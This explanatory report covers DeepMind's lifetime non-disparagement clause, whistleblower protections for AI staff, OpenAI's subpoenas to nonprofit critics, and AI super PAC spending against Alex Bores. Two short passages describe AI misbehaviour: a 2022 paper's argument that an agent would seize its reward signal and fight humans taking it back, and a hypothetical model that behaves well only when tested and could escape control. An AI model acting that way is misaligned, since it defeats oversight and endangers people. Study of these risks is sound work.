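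### DeepMind and talk of extinction

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They considered an agent that learns by trying to earn rewards delivered through a physical signal. The agent can't tell from experience whether people are rewarding it for doing the task or only the signal matters. A capable enough agent would have reason to find out by taking control of the signal, and then to use as much energy as it could get to keep anyone from taking it back. Cohen wrote on Twitter that, under the conditions they had identified, an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely".

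Hutter was a senior researcher at DeepMind, and the journal listed him as such. After Vice covered the paper, Google told the site that the listing was an error and that DeepMind had played no part in the work, which Hutter had done for the Australian National University, where he was also a professor. Google's account is believable and the paper stayed in print, so the company distanced itself from the claim without suppressing it. An employee considering a similar paper might still have concluded that the company didn't want its name on one.

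In September 2026, a former member of DeepMind's communications staff described a stricter rule, a ban on discussing extinction publicly. A communications employee would be in a good position to know about such a rule. But this is one person's account, and DeepMind's recent conduct does not fit a ban. Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim, another DeepMind executive, both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Ibrahim has since argued that not discussing existential risk would be irresponsible, according to Fortune (2026). *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025) describes research in which DeepMind staff warned of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". If there was a ban, DeepMind has either dropped it or exempted work that management approves.

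A company that requires approval for interviews can still influence what its researchers say. Communications departments often want the right to edit a podcast before its release, and a researcher who embarrasses the company in one interview may not get permission for the next. Someone who wants to keep warning the public about AI therefore has a reason to soften their criticism of their employer.

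### DeepMind's lifetime clause

Non-disparagement at DeepMind became a public issue because of Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London who worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She resigned in October 2026, mainly over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who quit because they feared AI would turn against humanity. But she also wrote in her resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would "definitely be a net evil".

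Liguori's contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and she told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the ban. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, she had long been ready to lose her job over her activism but said that "being sued by Google is different". She also described milder restrictions inside the company. A senior manager refused her request to discuss an Israeli contract at a team meeting, and links she posted in internal channels disappeared if they contained the word "genocide", under a policy against "aggressive language". Many employers limit political argument at work, and those limits didn't stop her from speaking elsewhere.

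Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that her resignation prompted British colleagues to check their own contracts, and that some found similar clauses. The Washington Post reported on the resulting dispute on November 3. It had seen one contract with no end date on the ban and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared the company's reaction. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) reports that dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. Nobody outside Google knows how many people the clause covers.

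The two employees told the Post that the clause made it harder to warn the public about AI. One said the public "deserves to know" about harms and that staff are often the only way people find out (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Neither the Post's report nor the accounts based on it identify a specific warning that the clause has stopped, so the evidence for a chilling effect is what staff say about their own fears.

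Google replied that it does not enforce the ban against former staff, and an executive told the British staff the same. Google had also recently removed the part of its standard contract that extended the ban beyond employment. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and Google pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. Staff want the clause deleted from existing contracts too, which Google has not done, so *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) overstates the change by calling it a U-turn. Google's promise also covers only former staff, so current staff, including the Post's two sources, remain under the ban.

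Still, Google's record is better evidence than OpenAI's was that the company won't enforce its terms. Liguori openly broke the clause, and Google responded by promising not to enforce it. OpenAI could say only that it had never used its power to cancel equity, but it had little reason to, because nearly everyone with equity to lose had signed the agreement.

One of the anonymous employees argued that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". That doesn't quite follow, since the clause could have survived from an old template. But that is a weaker excuse now that Google has removed the clause from new contracts and knows that it worries staff. Google could avoid the tedium of changing thousands of contracts by writing to everyone to waive the clause, as OpenAI did within days.

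There are several reasons to doubt that Google could enforce the agreement. Under British employment law, a contract term is void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, meaning whistleblowing that meets certain conditions. Under the Human Rights Act, judges must not block publication before a trial unless the company is likely to win. A court might also hold Google to its promise under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can stop a party from going back on an assurance that others have relied on. But Google could still sue over criticism that isn't a protected disclosure, and an informal assurance to staff is easier to withdraw than a signed waiver.

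A small risk of a lawsuit can be enough to keep people quiet. Suppose a former engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that Google will sue, and that defending the case would cost £500,000. The expected cost is only £10,000, but the engineer fears the 2% chance of losing their house.

### What whistleblower law protects

The "Right to Warn" letter complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. Legislators have since closed part of that gap.

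California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Staff may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection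 covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. A whistleblower may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent. No contract can waive these rights, but they are of little use to DeepMind's staff in London because Britain has left the EU.

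Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects current and former workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe it tends to show that someone's health or safety is being endangered or is likely to be, even if nobody has broken a law. Workers who go to the press must meet stricter conditions. They must not be acting for personal gain, and they must usually have told their employer or a regulator first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The Act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious matters, but going public must still be reasonable in the circumstances.

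The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. The bill would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. They could report to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and could not waive these protections in an employment contract. The bill will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

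### A danger that breaks no law

In a hypothetical case, an engineer whose job is to make a new model run faster notices that it behaves well only when it detects that someone is testing it. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it will escape human control and kill thousands of people. Her manager has listened to her concerns and decided to release the model anyway. The company has followed its published safety rules and, as far as she knows, has broken no law.

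| Law | Would it cover her? | Must the danger break a law? | Could she tell the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, because managing safety risks isn't part of her job | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes, if she works in the EU | Yes, or at least defeat the purpose of one | Sometimes |
| British law | Yes, if she works in Britain | No | Sometimes |
| Federal bill, not in force | Yes | No | No |

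In California, her best course might be to take her evidence to a colleague on the safety team, who could report it to the attorney general. In Paris, she could argue that a company that releases such a model has not properly reduced a systemic risk and has therefore broken the AI Act, but she would have to make a technical case about what counts as adequate risk reduction.

British law looks the most helpful, but it may not protect an engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. In *Kraus v Penney* (2003), a case about a possible breach of a legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as "more probable than not". If a tribunal applied the same reading to a catastrophe, she might not get the protection that an engineer who put the chance at 60% would have. She could reply that the test is whether people are likely to be endangered, not whether they are likely to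 die, and that anyone facing a 10% chance of death is already in danger. That seems the better reading, but she would risk her career by relying on it.

In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a protected disclosure needs enough factual content to tend to show wrongdoing or danger. A former employee who says only "I don't trust this company with superintelligence" probably fails that test, even though the remark reveals no secret and few people would call it dangerous to publish. A lifetime ban on criticism covers such remarks, so a former DeepMind engineer who makes one is relying mainly on Google's promise not to sue.

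## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

During its litigation with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding documents from them although they were not part of the lawsuit. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Several of them said OpenAI was trying to frighten them.

### How a subpoena works

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to testify. Government agencies can issue them, and *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself received one from the Federal Trade Commission in October 2026. In an American civil lawsuit, each side's lawyers can also issue subpoenas without first asking a judge. They do so during discovery, the stage before trial when both sides gather evidence, and can subpoena anyone who might have some. If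 someone ignores a subpoena, a judge can hold them in contempt of court.

A recipient who thinks a subpoena goes too far can send a written objection, usually within 14 days. The sender must then give up, negotiate a narrower request or ask a judge to order compliance. The recipient can also ask a judge to narrow or quash (cancel) the subpoena. Federal rules limit discovery to material relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. They also require lawyers to avoid unduly burdening the recipient.

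The First Amendment gives campaigning groups some extra protection against forced disclosure. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights organisation to reveal its members, who might have faced reprisals. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that this protection also covers a campaign's private discussions of strategy. A party that wants records of those discussions for a lawsuit must show that they are highly relevant and not available elsewhere.

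These protections help a group much less if it can't afford a lawyer. *Declaration of Joshua A. Baskin* (Baskin, 2025), a filing in an unrelated case, lists one Silicon Valley partner's rate as $1,194 an hour. The Midas Project, one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed, had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, enough for at most 63 hours of that partner's time. A cheaper lawyer could write an objection in a few hours, but only if the recipient knows it can object. Complying in full means searching years of emails and texts, and The Midas Project's only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. A large company can give the same job to its legal department. Laws that let defendants get a SLAPP dismissed quickly are little help here, because a subpoena contains no legal claim for a judge to dismiss.

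### OpenAI's fight with Musk

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years as a nonprofit. In August 2024 he sued it in federal court, accusing Altman and others of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. OpenAI was then planning to restructure its business as a more conventional for-profit company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object.

By this time Musk also owned a competitor, xAI. In February 2025, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, and its board unanimously refused. Musk said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI dropped its for-profit plans, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. In April, OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing him of a "relentless" campaign that included press attacks, harassing lawsuits and a "sham bid". Evidence that Musk had secretly paid other people to attack the company would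 have supported the counterclaims.

OpenAI had some reason to suspect that Musk was privately recruiting allies. Court filings showed that he had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about helping to finance the takeover, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI subpoenaed Meta in June, and Meta objected in July. OpenAI then asked the court to force Meta to comply, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*.

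In early August, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time staff, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. One was for Encode and the other for Calvin himself. A sheriff's deputy brought them to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

On August 19, a man knocked on Johnston's door in Oklahoma with another pair of subpoenas, one for Johnston and one for The Midas Project. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists five more recipients: the San Francisco Foundation, the consumer group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the Future of Life Institute. The institute received its subpoena on October 2, though its president, Max Tegmark, had received a personal one in August.

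### What OpenAI demanded

Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests to Encode. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces them in full. The table shortens them.

| No. | What OpenAI wanted from Encode | Limited to Musk and suspected allies? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on Musk's involvement in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Documents on involvement by Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Encode's advocacy and lobbying about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
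| 3 | Communications with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Documents on gifts, grants, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | The names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | All documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | No |
| 7 | All documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
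| 8 | Documents on Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | All documents and communications about Musk's bid, or any other bid, for OpenAI | Partly |

Calvin received the subpoena while California's legislators were still debating SB 53, which Encode co-sponsored. He said OpenAI was asking for his private texts and emails with legislators, former OpenAI employees, and college students. None of the nine requests mentions legislators or former employees, but a demand for "all" communications about the bill or about OpenAI's structure covers messages with both groups.

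The subpoena to Johnston asked for the names of all his group's funders and everything it had about OpenAI's governance and possible investors. It did not mention SB 53. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. His group, The Midas Project, had helped publish The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company that relied partly on confidential conversations with former staff. OpenAI could have learned from the documents which of its former employees had talked.

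Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to produce everything about two other California bills: SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, and AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

### Kwon's explanation and the replies

Calvin said little publicly until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he didn't want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. On October 10 he accused the company on X of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon answered that Encode had inserted itself into the lawsuit by filing a brief in support of Musk, and that it had not fully disclosed its funding. He wrote that a safety group siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on", and that a subpoena was a routine way to answer them. He said the deputy was working for a process-serving firm, as deputies often do part-time, and had phoned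 ahead to arrange the visit.

Encode had filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider gives a court its view on a legal question without joining the case. Delaware's attorney general filed one too. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, said it was highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing one, and that Encode's brief had included information about its funding. Page had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups to oppose the restructuring, but he accepted that OpenAI was entitled to evidence of harassment by Musk if its requests were narrow and well founded.

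Encode's support for Musk's position was weak evidence that he was paying for it. Many people who worry about AI safety opposed the restructuring because they thought it would weaken the nonprofit's control over a dangerous technology, and they would have opposed it no matter who was suing.

The brief also can't be the reason for the other subpoenas, since Page knew of no brief from The Midas Project, Ekō or Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Kwon said in a second post that several groups, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Johnston replied that The Midas Project was 19 months old, which means it was formed in about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI. Kwon therefore had a point about the timing, but The Midas Project had also criticized Musk, saying he ran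 xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

Ekō seemed even less likely to be working for Musk, since it had campaigned for his removal from his government post and put up a billboard in Times Square showing him in a crown. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* (Belanger, 2025) reports that, according to Ekō's director, the group told OpenAI before the subpoena arrived that small donors provided over 70% of its money. The San Francisco Foundation says it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI could have checked these claims by asking only for documents about Musk. It had more reason to look for ties to him at the Future of Life Institute, because he had given it $10 million in 2015.

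Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought there was plenty of public material to fight him with. He considered the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms worse, and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". His posts are better evidence of how the subpoenas looked than of the company's motives, which he didn't claim to know.

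### What became of the requests

Encode objected in writing and handed over nothing. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Encode told OpenAI that Musk did not fund it and heard nothing more. Johnston also did not produce everything OpenAI had asked for. Kwon wrote in October that the lawyer for Johnston's nonprofit had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he added. No court appears to have ruled on the nonprofits' subpoenas, so it is unclear which requests a judge would have allowed.

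The court restricted OpenAI's wider search for evidence against Musk. In August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's counterclaims proceed, but only after the trial of Musk's claims, according to *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk*. Later that month, a judge who had let OpenAI look into the takeover bid began to reconsider, citing the scope of what OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". A magistrate judge then postponed further discovery about the bid and any part Meta had played in it, according to Koenig (2025) in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. Calvin fairly cited the court's criticism as a rebuke to OpenAI, but the ruling was about Musk's bid, not the nonprofits.

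OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Neither attorney general objected, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). The same order ruled on OpenAI's request to exclude testimony from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk had hired as an expert witness. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let Russell testify that AI carries substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to build it anyway. But she excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, to the extent that it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of extinction, which he had not adopted as his own. This was an ordinary ruling on evidence and did not stop Russell from giving his opinion elsewhere.

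Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, which began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On May 18, the jury deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Musk had organised a campaign against it. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that, a week later, his lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims.

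### What the subpoenas cost the nonprofits

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston also found a lawyer, but every insurer he then approached refused to cover him against legal costs. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A watchdog without insurance has to think harder before publishing anything a rich company might sue over, though OpenAI may not have foreseen this effect.

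Calvin and Johnston both kept speaking out, and the subpoenas brought them far more attention. Others may have become more cautious. Zeff found that many nonprofit leaders would speak to him that October only anonymously, because they feared retaliation against their groups. They had just seen both the subpoenas and Sacks' attack on Anthropic, so it's hard to say how much of their fear was due to OpenAI. Former employees who had confided in The Midas Project also had a new reason to worry, even though OpenAI never got the group's files.

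Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained to Field that the press was now writing about subpoenas instead of the real story, which was who would control the assets of an enormous charity.

### Did OpenAI mean to intimidate its critics?

No publicly known internal message shows what OpenAI wanted from the subpoenas, so the evidence of intent is mostly in the requests themselves. The questions about Musk's funding and involvement made sense for the lawsuit, although James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see how such funding would be relevant. Gonzalez Rogers later ruled that Musk's financial incentives were directly at issue, and that his political activities were relevant if he had used political power to harm OpenAI. Secret payments from Musk to OpenAI's critics would have been at least as relevant.

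The request for all of Encode's funders went further. One argument for it is that a donor can hide a donation by sending it through another organisation, so Encode might not know if Musk was the source. But the request would also have exposed every donor with no connection to him, and the First Amendment gives such donors some protection.

The demand for everything about OpenAI's structure is harder to defend. The restructuring was central to Musk's lawsuit, but emails that critics wrote about it in 2025 could hardly show what OpenAI had promised Musk a decade earlier.

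The demand about SB 53 had the weakest connection to the case. Kwon said that "all" was standard language that lawyers negotiate down, and that critics were ignoring the many surrounding references to Musk. Lawyers do often start by asking for too much. But the second request already covered Musk's involvement in Encode's lobbying about OpenAI, so most of what the SB 53 request added would have had nothing to do with him. That material would have shown OpenAI how its opponents were lobbying for a bill it wanted to weaken. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but the company had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed certain federal or European safety agreements. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from the law's main requirements.

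Ray Seilie, a litigator who spoke to NBC News, thought OpenAI was sincere. He said it could have made Calvin answer questions under oath for a full day if it had wanted to harass him, but it asked only for documents. That counts against the most hostile interpretation, though a company can intimidate someone without using every means available.

OpenAI asked a judge to enforce its subpoena to Meta but not the one to Encode, which is also ambiguous evidence of its motives. OpenAI may have wanted only to frighten Encode, without badly needing the documents. But it may instead have believed Encode's denial, or expected to lose after the magistrate judge's ruling.

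The journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That would explain why the requests were so broad, even if OpenAI had no plan to silence anyone. It fits less well with how OpenAI responded to complaints. In 2024 the company apologised for its exit terms and withdrew them within days, but in 2025 Kwon defended the subpoenas, including the SB 53 request. Grimmelmann pointed out that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

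## Campaign money against supporters of AI safety laws

In 2024, investors and AI companies fought SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, mainly with lobbying and open letters. The next year, OpenAI reportedly demanded a nonprofit's files on the bill. By 2026, people on both sides of the debate over AI laws were spending tens of millions of dollars on elections, and the most expensive fight was over a New York legislator who had written a law similar to SB 1047.

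### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and report serious incidents to the state. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

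The rumour that the bill would send start-up founders to jail came from a clause in early versions that required developers to certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. Y Combinator, which invests in young start-ups, asked founders to sign a letter warning of jail, and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar claim on a podcast. But in California people commit perjury only if they wilfully state something they know to be false. A founder who honestly misjudged a model's dangers would not have been guilty, and few founders could afford a $100 million training run anyway. Y Combinator denied spreading misinformation and said the bill was vague. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August 2024, before the bill reached Newsom.

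Newsom did not mention jail in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if a smaller, specialised model proved just as dangerous. He also thought that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and that it could hold back innovation. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support. It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, since Newsom could have reached his stated reasons without it.

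*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) traces AI companies' involvement in elections to the fight over AI safety laws. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the industry's main super PAC was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state laws.

### The RAISE Act and Leading the Future

Alex Bores, a former data scientist at the software company Palantir, sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a member of the State Assembly. The Act requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone engineer a virus, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

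The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025. It banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Before signing the Act in December, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to agree to drop the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, and bring most of the rest into line with California's SB 53.

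Two months after the legislature's vote, technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) uses Federal Election Commission filings to identify the largest donations. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Other donors include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity.

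OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the network, though its policy chief reportedly helped conceive it (News Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). Leading the Future is also formally separate from its nonprofit offshoot, which paid influencers to promote American AI.

The network says it supports regulation but wants Congress to set one national standard instead of leaving regulation to the states. Its stated mission is to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China, "and those who support that agenda", as quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win. When the network announced its campaign against him in November 2025, its leaders called the RAISE Act an example of the patchwork of state laws that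 would slow American progress.

That explanation fit the network's position less well after Hochul signed the weaker Act. Leading the Future supported the final law but kept opposing Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Bores had also promised to seek more AI safety rules in Congress, which gave the network a reason other than revenge to oppose him.

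### Advertisements about other things

Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores, in late 2025, attacked his support for AI regulation, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Later advertisements mostly tried to make Democrats distrust him. Some attacked his work at Palantir, which supplied software for immigration enforcement. Bores says he quit over the company's immigration work. Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was helping to pay for the attacks.

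Another advertisement brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to support Bores in 2022. It asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" By June, Leading the Future was also calling Bores the only candidate in the race who was bought and paid for, because groups with money from Anthropic supported him.

The largest of those groups belonged to a network run by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who set it up to counter Leading the Future. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that supports stronger AI safeguards and does not have to name its donors. Its affiliated super PACs include Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Even so, $20 million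 for public education frees other donations for campaigning. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter of 2026, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to another of its super PACs.

Carson denies that his network is a tool of Anthropic. *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that he said the network had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. The network's advertisements for Bores did mention AI, praising him for writing a law to "hold big tech accountable".

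Outside Manhattan, both networks' advertisements mostly avoided AI. One, for example, praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey that ranked AI 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters, so advertisers seeking votes had good reason to discuss other issues.

### The vote in Manhattan

Super PACs must tell the FEC how much they spend for or against each candidate. Based on those records, AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports that Leading the Future spent $8.15 million opposing Bores and that groups linked to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him.

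Other counts of the money supporting Bores are lower, mostly because they include fewer groups. Sataua puts the Public First network's share at about $15 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million. Another group, Dream NYC, spent at least $1.7 million. Its two biggest donors were an employee of Anthropic and an employee of OpenAI, so the race was not simply one company against another.

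On June 23, 2026, Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won the primary with 39.1% of the vote. Bores came second with 35.0%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, got 11%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but Lasher had large advantages of his own. Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, had endorsed Lasher, his former aide, in February, and many people already saw Lasher as the heir apparent, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)*. Hochul supported him too. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026) report in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million into a super PAC for Lasher. Adding that to the money spent against Bores makes the two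 sides almost even, at about $18 million and $19 million.

Bores also did far better than early polls suggested. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that a March poll for a rival's campaign put him at 11%, when prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead. Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks the backlash against Leading the Future lifted Bores from single digits to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is not neutral, and $19 million of advertising in support of Bores would also help explain the rise.

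Bores's vote share is not enough to separate the effect of the attacks from that of the friendly advertising and the publicity. Suppose he would have won 20% in a race without any AI money. He would finish on 35% if the attacks took away 10 points and the advertising and publicity added 25, but also if the attacks had no effect and the help added 15. The attacks would have lost him the nomination in the first case, while the $8 million spent on them would have been wasted in the second.

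The attacks plausibly mattered. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found in 2018 that campaign contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in American general elections, where most people vote for their party. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

The vote was not a rejection of AI regulation either, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Carson said before the vote that his side would win either way.

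### The rest of the 2026 elections

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to CNBC. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and they had won all but the one in Manhattan.

Those records are weak evidence of the groups' power, because both groups often backed incumbents or other likely winners. The same problem affects the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, used to advise Fairshake. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92% for 2026, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

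Sataua reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. Most of it went to primaries. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Contested general election races had received only 5% of direct spending. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election in the end, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

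Observers told Sledge that the super PACs held back because they had realised how unpopular AI was. The super PACs may also have been following Fairshake's strategy of giving money to likely winners, who can return the favour once in office.

The table lists some of the closer November contests in which either network had spent money. The figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

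| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First network | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), jointly with a super PAC that promotes data centres | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | – | Don Davis (D) |
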